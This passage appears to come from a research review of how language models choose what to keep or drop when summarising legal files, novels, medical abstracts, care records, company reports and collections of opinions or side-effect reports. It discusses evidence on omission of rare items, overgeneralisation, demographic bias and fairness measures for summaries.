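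The formula gives rare roles higher scores by design. If a summary covers two roles equally well, a role with 10% of the arguments scores more than four times as high as a role with 50%. A high score alone is therefore not evidence that models neglect rare roles. To rule out this inflation, Elaraby and Litman also ran the analysis without the adjustment. Their firmest result is that a reader is more likely to learn how a case ended than which question the court had to answer.

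But models also leave out some endings. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) gave 12 models the full files of 100 civil rights lawsuits, the longest of them around 500,000 tokens. The prompt defined 26 items that a summary should cover where they applied. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, scored 0.97 out of 1 for the filing date but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 for the three items about settlements. The top five models all did worst on settlements, court monitoring and related cases, with scores below 0.2.

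Models scored low on settlement terms, which occurred in only 8 of the 100 cases, and on monitoring, which occurred in only 15. This could mean that models drop a topic once it becomes rare enough in its genre, which would contradict the result for adverse effects. But these items also differed from the filing date in other ways, any of which could explain the low scores. They usually appeared near the end of very long files, the files mentioned them less often, and many had several parts to get right. Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations.

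A further test makes it unlikely that models leave out settlements because they lack the knowledge to identify them. Dou and colleagues had smaller open models go through each file in pieces and look for one item at a time. This recovered 37 percentage points more of the settlement details than the summaries by the top five models contained, but it also produced more false entries. The procedure changed three things at once: the inputs were shorter, the request was specific, and nothing had to fit into a summary. Still, if a small model can find a settlement when asked for it, the large model probably fails to mention it because of difficulty reading a very long file or because of how it chooses what to report.

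### Novels

Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, tested how newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarise 150 public-domain novels. They used another model to match every sentence of these summaries, and of Wikipedia's plot summaries, to the chapters it described. The matching had good but imperfect accuracy.

The largest models left out about as many chapters as people did. The Wikipedia summaries skipped 22% of chapters, compared with 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17% for GPT 5.4. Some small models skipped more than 40%. The model figures include summaries for which the model received only the title and author and had to rely on its training.

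Comparing summaries written from a book's title alone with those written from its full text helps show what training contributes. With the title alone, models' summaries covered the book about as evenly as human summaries did. With the full text in the prompt, most models gave extra weight to the ending, and larger models did so more. On a scale where 0 is the start of the book and 1 is the end, the average sentence referred to a point at 0.53 with the title alone, 0.57 with the text, and 0.54 in the human summaries. The differences are small, but the charts for individual models show a clear spike in the last chapters. The extra weight appeared only when the text was in the prompt, so an effect of position or a learned habit of looking for outcomes would explain it better than familiarity with a famous plot.

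The researchers also examined the attention of one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on four of the novels. For about nine in ten summary sentences about *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the chapter that received the most attention was one the sentence described. For *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters, this was true of less than a third of sentences. If attention often falls on the wrong chapters in long inputs, a model could omit an important detail without having ranked it low.

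A plot summary may skip a chapter without leaving out anything the reader needs. Nobody in the study judged which of the missing events a reader should have known about.

### Threats survive retelling

An older experiment came closer to varying severity. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had an early version of ChatGPT summarise a story, then summarise its summary, then summarise that second summary. They used stories from earlier experiments with people and tracked which details remained.

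One of the texts was a consumer report on a running shoe. It included a threat (the strap could cause sprained ankles), a complaint (the fabric might smell) and neutral facts. Across the three rounds, the model kept threat-related statements at a rate about 52 percentage points higher than the rest. In other stories, it favoured gossip and other social information (by 32 points), negative events over positive ones (12 points) and details that matched gender stereotypes over those that did not (6 points). Most of the loss occurred in the first round, so one ordinary summary was enough to produce the pattern.

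The stereotype result fits the worry that models favour familiar content. The threat result is encouraging for drug safety, because the model kept the warning and dropped the trivia, and liver failure is also a threat. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute both results to the text the model learned from, where threats and stereotypes are common because people like to pass them on. This is an inference, as the experiment did not examine the training data. If it is right, the model kept the warning because warnings are familiar, not because a sprained ankle is serious, and it might treat an equally serious danger of an unfamiliar kind quite differently.

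The model dates from January 2023, and each experiment used only five chains. The result is historical but useful because it shows that severity and familiarity can influence a model's choice of content in the same direction, and that a test with only familiar dangers cannot separate their effects.

### What is left of the simple claim

Models tend to keep names, central events, conclusions and warnings, so the kind of content seems to matter a good deal. They do not, as a general rule, keep what is common and drop what is rare. Adverse effects stayed in summaries although most abstracts do not mention them, threats outlasted neutral facts, and word counts did not predict which words models kept.

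These experiments do not show that a summary will include a rare but serious item. Settlement terms, the rarest topic with a usable measurement, appeared in 8% of cases, more than 25 times as often as the liver failures. Even so, the models nearly always failed to report them properly. In terms of Peyrard's formula, the experiments give some evidence about d, an item's share of the source, but almost none about k, its share of the reader's or the model's background knowledge.

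Most of the models in these studies are also a year or more out of date. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models scored 65% on average. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, so these results give only indirect evidence of how well the models choose content for a summary.

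To isolate the effect of familiarity, an experiment would have to vary how often something occurs in training text while holding its severity constant. A search of the literature found no study of summarising that does this. Researchers do control frequency in other tasks. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests how models cope with rare words, using pairs of sentences in which word frequency is controlled. *Adam's Law* (2026) argues that models handle common phrasing more easily. It uses public text to estimate how common a phrase is, because the training data of many models are secret.

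The same techniques would work for summaries. A researcher could choose two conditions that doctors consider equally serious, one that medical writing discusses often and one that it seldom mentions. The researcher would then put three reports of each condition into separate but otherwise identical batches of 1,000 reports, in the same positions and in sentences of the same length. With an open model such as OLMo-2, whose training text is public, the researcher could also count how often each condition occurs in that text. If the summaries included the better-known condition more often across many such pairs, familiarity would be the most likely explanation.

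## How summaries of one document lose exceptions and particular groups

A summary can include the right finding and still mislead if it omits the conditions attached to that finding. Medical results hold for certain patients at a certain dose, often with exceptions. The words that state these limits are easy to cut because the sentence usually reads well without them.

The table shows four steps in shortening an invented sentence about a trial of a new medicine: "In 412 adults with healthy livers, 10 mg of the medicine a day for 12 weeks reduced migraines from six to four a month, but it had no effect in patients over 65."

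| What goes | What remains | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients, dose and duration | In adults with healthy livers, the medicine reduced migraines from six to four a month, but it had no effect in patients over 65. | Any dose will do. |
| The exception | In adults with healthy livers, the medicine reduced migraines from six to four a month. | It works for 70-year-olds. |
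| The group studied | The medicine reduced migraines from six to four a month. | The trial included people with liver disease. |
| The size of the effect and the past tense | The medicine reduces migraines. | It will work for anyone. |

The original has 33 words and the last version has four. Every word of the short version has a basis in the source, but the omissions make it claim more than the source does, which is close to fabrication. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of how well models support clinical claims with quotations, uses the term *scope inflation* for a claim about a broader group than the one in the source.

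*Faithful by Design* (2026), a scheme for judging summaries of clinical trials, requires summaries for doctors to represent dosing and patient selection criteria accurately, among other things. For insurers and others who pay for treatment, it emphasises statistical significance and comparisons with other treatments.

A model may drop a limiting clause simply to shorten the text, because the clause is long and grammatically optional. In that case, it should make little difference whether the clause names a common group or an unusual one. Alternatively, the model may favour the typical case, which is a form of the preference for familiar content.

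### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

The best-known evidence comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, in which Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the summaries were of abstracts, 100 from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and 100 from general science and psychology journals such as *Nature*.

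They looked for three kinds of broadening. A *generic* describes a whole category without saying how many members the result covers, as in "the medicine reduces migraines". A change from past to present tense makes a result from one study sound true in general. A recommendation, such as "doctors should offer the medicine", goes beyond describing the results. A text counted as generalised if its conclusions contained any of these even once. Two people coded the texts. As a check, a third person coded 100 of them without knowing which ones models had written, and mostly agreed with the first two.

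The table shows the share of generalised texts for the 100 medical abstracts. The simple prompt just asked for a summary, while the accuracy prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash means the researchers did not test that combination.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
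| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

One abstract that Llama 3.3 summarised reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting body mass index. Llama's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary kept the age group and the disease but left out the doses, the 26 weeks, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index.

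Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* reported a 39-fold increase for Llama 3.3. That figure is the paper's odds ratio. The share of generalised texts rose from 20% to 89%, making it about four and a half times as large.

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, though the trend is uneven. ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 certainly did worse. The Claude models went from 19% to 40%, but no Claude model differed significantly from the abstracts. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek both did slightly better than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

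### Asking for accuracy

Across the models, the accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), but the effect varied a lot. DeepSeek's share of generalised conclusions nearly doubled, Llama 3.3's had little room to rise, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell.

Nobody knows why the prompt backfired. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest it may be like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that the prompt led some models to write longer summaries, which had more chances to include a broad sentence. One such sentence was enough for a summary to count as generalised.

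People sometimes leave out exceptions too. *The summary that ate the caveat*, an online guide to this problem, reports that asking models for accuracy roughly doubled overgeneralisation, but it doesn't mention that the same request made Claude overgeneralise less.

The *temperature* setting, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, had a larger effect. At temperature 0, the model nearly always takes the most probable word. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. This is some evidence against the idea that models broaden results because broad wording is more probable, since a lower temperature should then have produced more broad claims. However, only 400 of the summaries used temperature 0.

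Compression doesn't explain everything either. Deleting a dose shortens a sentence, but changing "reduced" to "reduces" saves no words, and GPT-4 Turbo made that kind of change in 41 of 200 summaries with the simple prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that preference tuning is a cause, because raters may favour answers that sound confident and widely applicable. That would bias summaries towards a familiar kind of sentence, the general statement, which is different from a bias towards a familiar kind of patient.

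### Is the standard too strict?

In the comparison with human writers, three models (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) summarised 100 full-length medical articles that experts had already summarised for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (4.85, interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. The Claude models, which were the most careful with abstracts, were not in this comparison.

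Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that both standards of comparison are unusually strict. Abstracts in leading medical journals are among the most cautious texts that scientists write, and *NEJM Journal Watch* is written for clinicians. Most readers want a summary to help them make sense of a study, which takes some generalising. Scientists also generalise far more freely in the discussion sections of their papers. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they did not judge whether the broader claims were justified.

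The objection holds for the medical abstracts, only 20% of which contained a generalised conclusion. But 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals contained one, so abstracts in general are not especially restrained. There is also some evidence that abstracts state results more strongly than discussion sections do. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. That study used one model and a few journals from a single publisher.

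The expert summaries were short but still kept to the scope of the articles, so a writer can be brief without broadening a result. Press officers or journalists, who have more reason to make a study sound exciting, might have done no better than the models.

A bigger difficulty is that the coding detects changes in grammar more reliably than changes that could harm readers. One of the paper's examples of overgeneralising is a DeepSeek summary about weight-loss surgery and cancer. It keeps the patients (adults with obesity), the comparison with people who had no surgery, and both outcomes. The main change is that surgery "is" associated with less cancer, where the abstract had "was". That change would harm few readers. But the coding would count "In adults with healthy livers, the medicine reduced migraines" as properly restricted, although it omits the dose and the exception for people over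 65. The percentages are therefore good evidence that models change the scope of claims, but a poor estimate of how often summaries omit a condition that matters.

### Tests on newer models

There seems to be no full repeat of this experiment on the models of late 2026. Grawitch tried the paper's three prompts on the paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably get the same kinds of generalisation. Grawitch acknowledges that a test of one article on two models is anecdotal.

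*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest large test, though it covers a harder task than summarising one document. It examines systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. For each report's main conclusions, one model searched the cited documents for support while another searched for limits and counter-evidence. A judging model then rated each conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5, and the researchers treat 3 or more as materially misleading.

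On the largest of four sets of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. So current systems still drop qualifications, at least when they combine many sources. The ranking also differs from the one in the earlier study, where Claude models kept closest to their sources and most of the GPT models did not. Those 2025 results come from older models and a different task, which limits their use for choosing a summariser now.

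Some of this overstatement happens because models don't read the sources they cite, rather than because of compression or typicality. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, so it couldn't include limitations it hadn't read.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) looked for a possible cause. They asked 432 people to rate 18 research conclusions and collected 100 sets of ratings from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce..."), in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Laypeople rated the generics as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the models' ratings were higher still. If models treat generics as especially credible, they may be more likely to write them. But the study did not examine summaries, and Trienes and colleagues found that models' ratings poorly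 predict what their summaries contain.

The results for laypeople matter regardless of the cause. A patient who reads "the medicine reduces migraines" is less likely than a scientist to mentally add "in the patients they studied".

### Company reports

Investors have a similar problem with the risks that companies disclose. *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text* (LeCompte, 2026) describes *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error*, a study by Grieser, Cookson, Fathollahi and Venugopal, revised in July 2026. It covers the risk sections of annual reports and the transcripts of quarterly earnings calls for S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2024. GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B summarised these texts. Grieser and colleagues distinguish omission from *injection*, where the model adds something of its own, and examine how each affects the summaries.

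The word "systematic" in their title matters because random errors tend to cancel out when an analyst compares many companies, but errors that always run in the same direction do not. Suppose each of 500 companies lists 20 risks, 19 that almost every company shares and one that is peculiar to it. A model that drops two risks at random from each list will keep about 90% of the peculiar ones. A model that drops only the peculiar risk from each list covers 95% of all the risks, which looks better than the first model's 90%, but it makes the companies indistinguishable.

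Annual reports show signs of the second pattern. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, summarised the reports of every company in the S&P 500 and found that the summaries leaned towards descriptions of the business and its strategy, and left out information that FutureSearch's analyst considered critical for valuing the company. Every annual report describes the business, so the model may be emphasising what is typical of the genre. But the description also comes near the front and takes up much of the report, which could lead even a model that had never seen another annual report to emphasise it.

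*Bloated Disclosures* (2023) found that when ChatGPT summarised company disclosures, its summaries of positive ones were more positive than the originals and its summaries of negative ones more negative. Someone who read only the summary of a mostly positive report would therefore see less of its bad news. Compression explains this well, because a short text has room for little more than the main message. The summaries still explained the stock market's reaction better than the full documents did, perhaps because investors also react to the main message.

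### Children, adults and older people

If models favour the typical patient, they should be worse at keeping track of unusual ones. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not See Age*, tested this with age, which often determines whether a treatment is safe. Their dataset, DemogSummary, contains 44 systematic reviews (articles that combine the evidence from many studies), of which 15 concern children, 14 adults and 15 older adults. Each model received the abstracts of the studies in a review, typically two or three dozen, and wrote a summary of them all. The researchers then calculated

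retention = reference age terms found in the summary / all reference age terms

where the reference terms, such as "young adults" or "infancy", came from the published review.

| Model | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Longformer | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

All three models did worst on adults, the group one would expect to be most typical. A simple preference for the typical case would produce the opposite result. The finding does fit the way people write, since "patients" usually suggests adults and the word "adult" can seem unnecessary. In Peyrard's formula, this corresponds to a positive β, which gives familiar information less weight. Leaving out "adult" can still be dangerous, because it makes a treatment tested only on adults look suitable for children.

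However, the evidence for an age difference is modest. The gap between adults and children is only 0.03 for GPT-4.1 Nano, and Longformer, a design from 2020, has the largest gap. The statistical tests compared models within each age group, so they do not establish that adults fared worse than the other groups. Each review also covered a single age group, so no model had to keep children and adults apart in the same summary, where confusing them would do the most harm.

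Telling the models which population the studies covered did not reliably help. For reviews about adults, Qwen's retention rose from 0.78 to 0.93, but GPT-4.1 Nano's fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and Longformer's stayed the same. Qwen also added more age groups and populations that were not in the published reviews.

### The same record with a different gender

In most of these studies the groups differ in more than one way, so it is hard to tell why a model dropped something. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, avoided this problem by changing only the person's gender. Social workers in London had written the source texts, which described the care needs of 617 older people. Llama 3 produced a male and a female version of each text, and software checked that the two had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence,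 apart from gendered words.

Four models then summarised both versions with six different length limits. Rickman counted how often the summaries used words from four lists, covering physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language such as "rude". The table gives the counts for the two newer models, both released in 2024.

| Model and theme | Women | Men | Difference for men |
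|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | +4.7% |
| Gemma: mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | +8.1% |
| Gemma: physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | +9.9% |
| Llama 3: physical health | 13,696 | 13,618 | −0.6% |
| Llama 3: mental health | 2,930 | 2,912 | −0.6% |
| Llama 3: physical appearance | 1,854 | 1,844 | −0.5% |

The differences were statistically significant for Gemma but not for Llama 3. Of two models from 2019, BART used about 6% more subjective language for men, and T5 showed no significant difference on any of the four themes, though both chose some individual words differently for men and women.

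The average change is small, but some individual changes are serious. In one pair, Gemma wrote that a man had been in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. For the woman with the identical record, it wrote "subsequent health complications". Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex", usually about a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women.

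Rickman also checked whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for men. A search for 54 medical terms across all the summaries found only 18 cases where a term was absent from the source, and 11 of those concerned women, so Gemma was leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing men's. Its phrasing may be part of the reason. Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and a man's by describing the person, and the word "text" appeared 5,042 times for women against 2,726 for men. When the length is capped, such an opening leaves less room for diagnoses.

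Compression alone cannot explain the difference, because both versions of a record were practically the same length and had the same limits. Something Gemma learned about men and women must have influenced what it kept. The evidence that training can affect selection when the source's content stays the same is stronger here than in the age study or the scientific abstracts.

Gemma was vaguer about women, but this is not clear evidence of a pull towards the typical case, because women were the majority in these records (361 of the 617 originals). Gemma's training text may connect men more closely with illness or disability, but Rickman did not examine that text. Llama 3 summarised the male and female versions of the same records without a measurable difference, so learning from human writing does not always lead a model to treat them differently.

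## Why rare reports are left out when many are summarised together

Many summaries cover a whole collection of documents, such as a month of customer complaints or 1,000 reports of side effects. A point that appears in hundreds of these documents seems to matter more than one that appears in three. A model can omit a rare report for this reason alone, even if training gave it no preference for familiar content.

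### What a request for "main themes" means

One short sentence can represent many similar reports. "Patients mostly reported nausea" covers 940 reports in four words, while "Three had liver failure" uses the same number of words to cover only three. A writer who wants to cover as many reports as possible in little space will therefore start with nausea.

A single report also justifies only a statement about one patient, not the general statement that many similar reports would support. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models often draw conclusions that are too broad. A model might avoid this mistake by leaving out a single report when it could have described it as a single case.

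The wording of a request can be enough to exclude rare reports. People often ask for the "main themes" of a collection, and a theme is normally something that recurs. Suppose an office assistant with no medical knowledge is asked for the main themes of the 1,000 reports. The assistant sorts the reports by side effect and describes every side effect that accounts for at least 5% of them. The summary includes nausea (94%) and headache (5.7%) but omits liver failure (0.3%), the most important finding, even though the assistant followed the instruction sensibly.

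If a model omits liver failure when asked for main themes, the omission is not evidence that training biased it. Asking it to "list every side effect in these reports" would be a better test. If it still omitted liver failure, the instruction could not be the reason, although the length of the input might be. The safety officer who asked for main themes probably assumed that liver failure would count as one.

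### Systems that count repetition

Some software treats repetition as a sign of importance even if the user never mentions themes. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system that groups matching claims from different documents and then chooses which groups to include in the summary. A small trained model rates each group, using features such as its size and the number of documents it draws on. The system then calculates

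score = trained rating − 0.5 × similarity to the most similar group already chosen

and keeps adding the group with the highest score until none exceeds a set threshold. The size of the liver-failure group would count against it, since it has three reports and nausea has 940. The subtraction would help it, because liver failure has little in common with nausea or headache. Its inclusion would depend on the threshold.

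Counting documents makes sense because an event is more likely to have happened when several independent sources report it, and a claim in only one of ten news articles may be a mistake. But a patient's liver failure normally appears only in that patient's report, so a single mention doesn't suggest that it is a mistake.

Scores for judging summaries can also reward points that many sources repeat. Malon (2023) proposed one such score for summaries of product reviews in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*. Software works out what share of the reviews support each sentence of the summary, then averages these shares. Sentences that repeat an earlier point in the summary or state something obvious, such as "it is a shoe", count as zero.

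For the 1,000 reports, a summary with one sentence about nausea would score 0.94. Adding a sentence about headache would lower the average to about 0.50, and adding a true sentence about liver failure would lower it to 0.33. A developer who used this score to choose between summarisers would favour those that omit rare reports.

Human summaries of sets of eight reviews scored 0.22 to 0.24 on average, only a little above sentences picked at random from the reviews (0.18 to 0.19). A program that searched for widely supported sentences reached 0.47. Malon's explanation is that people find it hard to remember and count so many opinions. They may also have thought that some less common points were worth including.

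### Recurring patterns in maternity incidents

Cosma, Kumar and colleagues (2024) describe an early system for safety reports in *Intelligent Multi-Document Summarisation for Extracting Insights on Racial Inequalities*. They worked with 188 anonymised British investigations of adverse incidents in maternity care. Their stated aim was to help prevent harm by "identifying recurring patterns and contributing factors".

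Their software selected sentences from the reports, mainly ones that described problems, and labelled them using a set of 27 concepts such as teamworking and language barriers. It then grouped similar sentences within each concept, joined each group into one text and passed it to a summariser. The researchers tried three summarisers (BART, DistilBART and T5), all very small by late-2026 standards. The summaries were about 50 words long.

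The labels gave rare subjects some protection because the system summarised each concept separately. Language barriers got their own summary even though they accounted for only 30 of the 3,760 sentences, compared with 530 for teamworking. Within a group, however, the 50 words had to cover many similar sentences, which left little room for an unusual one.

On average, the summaries contained about 7% of the distinct words in their source text. BART's summaries for the concept of assessment and testing contained about 3%, and Cosma and colleagues warn that the model may have omitted important details. The percentages don't measure whether it did, because a summary can leave out most of the words and still include every finding.

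One of the two published samples includes an event from a single case, in which a senior doctor did not see the mother in person until 2 hours and 50 minutes after staff first noticed abnormalities in the baby's heart rate. A system for finding recurring patterns can therefore include an individual event, although nothing in its design ensures this. The system also records which sentences went into each group. A reader can use this record to check what a summary contains, but would have to read the whole group to find out what the summary omits.

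### Three thousand opinions

The best evidence on what happens to unusual contributions comes from summaries of public opinion. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025, revised 2026), Zhu, Yang and colleagues collected written opinions from 3,000 people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives.

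Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of these opinions, and another 4,500 people judged them, with six judges for each summary. Each judge wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary represented it. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was and whether policymakers should use it. Finally, they compared it with a second summary.

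The researchers used 3,600 of these sets of judgments to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary. On the other 900 sets, its scores had an average rank correlation of about 0.48 with the human scores, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. A correlation of 0.48 is still only moderate, and the rest of the study relies on DeliberationJudge.

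Eighteen models then summarised between 10 and 300 opinions at a time. Their overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose as the input grew from 10 to about 100 opinions, then levelled off. But rare opinions have little effect on an average. If three opinions out of 300 went from a perfect score to zero, the average would fall by only 0.01.

To study minority opinions directly, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and the other about how AI had changed people's lives. The models received all 1,000 at once. The researchers identified minorities in two ways:

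- **Self-report.** They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and counted those who answered yes.
- **Outlier detection.** Software converted each opinion into 384 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings had similar numbers. It sorted the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions into eight topics, then looked for isolated opinions within each group.

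The software measured isolation with the *local outlier factor*:

LOF = average density around the 20 nearest opinions / density around the opinion itself

Density is high where many opinions lie close together, so a value well above 1 means an opinion is more isolated than its neighbours. For tariffs, the researchers took the 10% of opinions with the highest values in each stance group, 108 in all.

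The table shows how much lower the minority opinions scored for representation.

| Method | Tariffs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Outlier detection | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the minorities' small size alone does not explain the gaps. Outlier detection on all ten original questions, with 300 opinions each, gave an average gap of 0.036. The gap was similar for every model (0.031 to 0.040).

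These gaps are consistent but modest. The judge's scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to eight points on the original rating scale, which the researchers had stretched to fit the comparisons between summaries, so a gap of 0.04 is about a third of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. It could mean that every unusual opinion came through slightly less clearly, or that a few disappeared while the others came through as clearly as common opinions. Which of these happened would be crucial for a report of liver failure, because in the second case the summary might omit it entirely.

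The two methods mostly picked out different people, with fewer than 10% of those in either minority appearing in both. Some people who thought they were in the minority held common views, such as being unsure about tariffs and wanting more data. Others had isolated views but did not see themselves as unusual, including one who used AI for help brewing kombucha.

Isolated opinions may have scored lower because few other people in the batch had written anything similar. This explanation is weaker for the self-reported minority, whose opinions often resembled everyone else's. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these people expressed themselves less confidently or clearly. The order of the opinions made no consistent difference.

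The study could not separate the effect of an opinion being rare in the batch from the effect of it being rare in the model's training text, because an opinion that is unusual among 1,000 Americans may also be unusual in that text. The automatic judge might also score unusual opinions less accurately. In addition, leaving the mention of kombucha out of a summary matters little to a policymaker.

### Measuring a fair share

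The usual standard for whether a summary treats a minority fairly is *proportional representation*, which requires the mix of content in the summary to match the mix in the source. If a third of hotel reviews are negative, a third of the summary should be negative too.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, point out that matching a summary's balance of positive and negative content to that of its source documents works badly when the documents repeat one another. Suppose four of a hotel's six reviews praise the view, one complains about noise and one complains about dirt. A summary with one sentence on each point would be two-thirds negative, though only a third of the reviews are. To bring it closer to the balance of the reviews, the writer would have to drop a complaint or repeat the praise.

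Li and colleagues propose counting how many documents each sentence covers. A small language model estimates the probability that a review supports a given sentence of the summary. A group's coverage is the average of these probabilities over all its reviews and all the sentences. Their measure for one summary is

Equal Coverage = average over groups of |coverage of the group − coverage of all the reviews|

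and a lower value is fairer. The table applies it to two summaries of the hotel reviews, assuming that each probability is either 0 or 1.

| Points in the summary | Negative sentences | Coverage of positive reviews | Coverage of negative reviews | Equal Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View, noise | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| View, noise, dirt | 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The shorter summary scores better on proportional representation because its negative share, 1/2, is closer to that of the reviews than the longer summary's 2/3. The longer summary scores better on Equal Coverage because it mentions everything. In a test on 25 real summaries where the two measures disagreed, human judgments of fairness were closer to Equal Coverage for 17 and to proportional representation for 8.

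Another of their measures, *Coverage Parity*, tests for bias across many summaries. A system that underrepresents positive reviews in half its summaries and negative reviews in the other half can score well because the errors cancel out. This is reasonable for detecting a consistent slant, but in drug safety, giving liver failure too much attention in one summary does not make up for omitting it from another. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) uses both measures to evaluate attempts to make models fairer.

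Li and colleagues tested 13 models on reviews, tweets and news. Their results for Amazon product reviews, summarised in sets of eight, are fairly direct evidence that how common an opinion is in a batch affects how much coverage it gets. When most of the reviews in a set were negative, all six models with a published breakdown gave negative reviews more than average coverage and positive reviews less. When most were positive, five of the six did the reverse. The measure averages over the reviews in each group, so the larger group did not get more coverage simply for being larger.

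The exception was GPT-3.5, which favoured negative reviews in both cases. Across all the Amazon sets, all 13 models gave negative reviews the most coverage relative to the average. This fits Acerbi and Stubbersfield's finding that ChatGPT tended to keep negative events, and is mildly encouraging for safety reports. But the smallest possible minority in a set of eight is 12.5%, about 40 times the share of the liver failures.

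Equal Coverage can detect the missing liver failures only if someone has chosen suitable groups. For a summary with one sentence on nausea and one on headache, it is about 0.17 if each side effect is a group, which is worse than for the shorter hotel summary. If the groups are "stomach complaints" and "everything else", it is about 0.01, which looks almost perfectly fair. This is because the three liver failures are grouped with 57 headaches, which the summary covers. With any grouping, the score does not depend on severity, so it would be the same if those three patients had only had hiccups.

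Other measures define fairness differently. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested 13 open models on news stories that left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets had all covered. Their "ratio fairness" compares the political mix of the summary with that of the articles, while their "equal fairness" measures whether each side gets the same space. The models tended to give centrist views too little space, and the largest models were often less fair than medium-sized ones. If nine articles lean left and one leans right, no summary can fully satisfy both standards.

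### Opinions and hazards

For opinions, there is a strong case for giving each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, imagine ten people, nine of whom hold one view and one the opposite. A summary that gives the two views equal space can be "highly misleading", since a reader would think opinion was evenly divided. Their rule gives a group with x% of the people control of x% of the space.

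Under this rule, very small groups get almost nothing. Three people out of 1,000 control 0.3% of a 100-word summary, which is less than a third of a word. The summary would need at least 1,334 words before their share could cover the four-word statement "three had liver failure". *Generative Social Choice* (2023), the earlier paper that Boehmer and colleagues build on, guarantees representation only to groups of at least n/k people, where n is the number of people and k the number of statements. With 1,000 people and ten statements, the minimum is 100 people.

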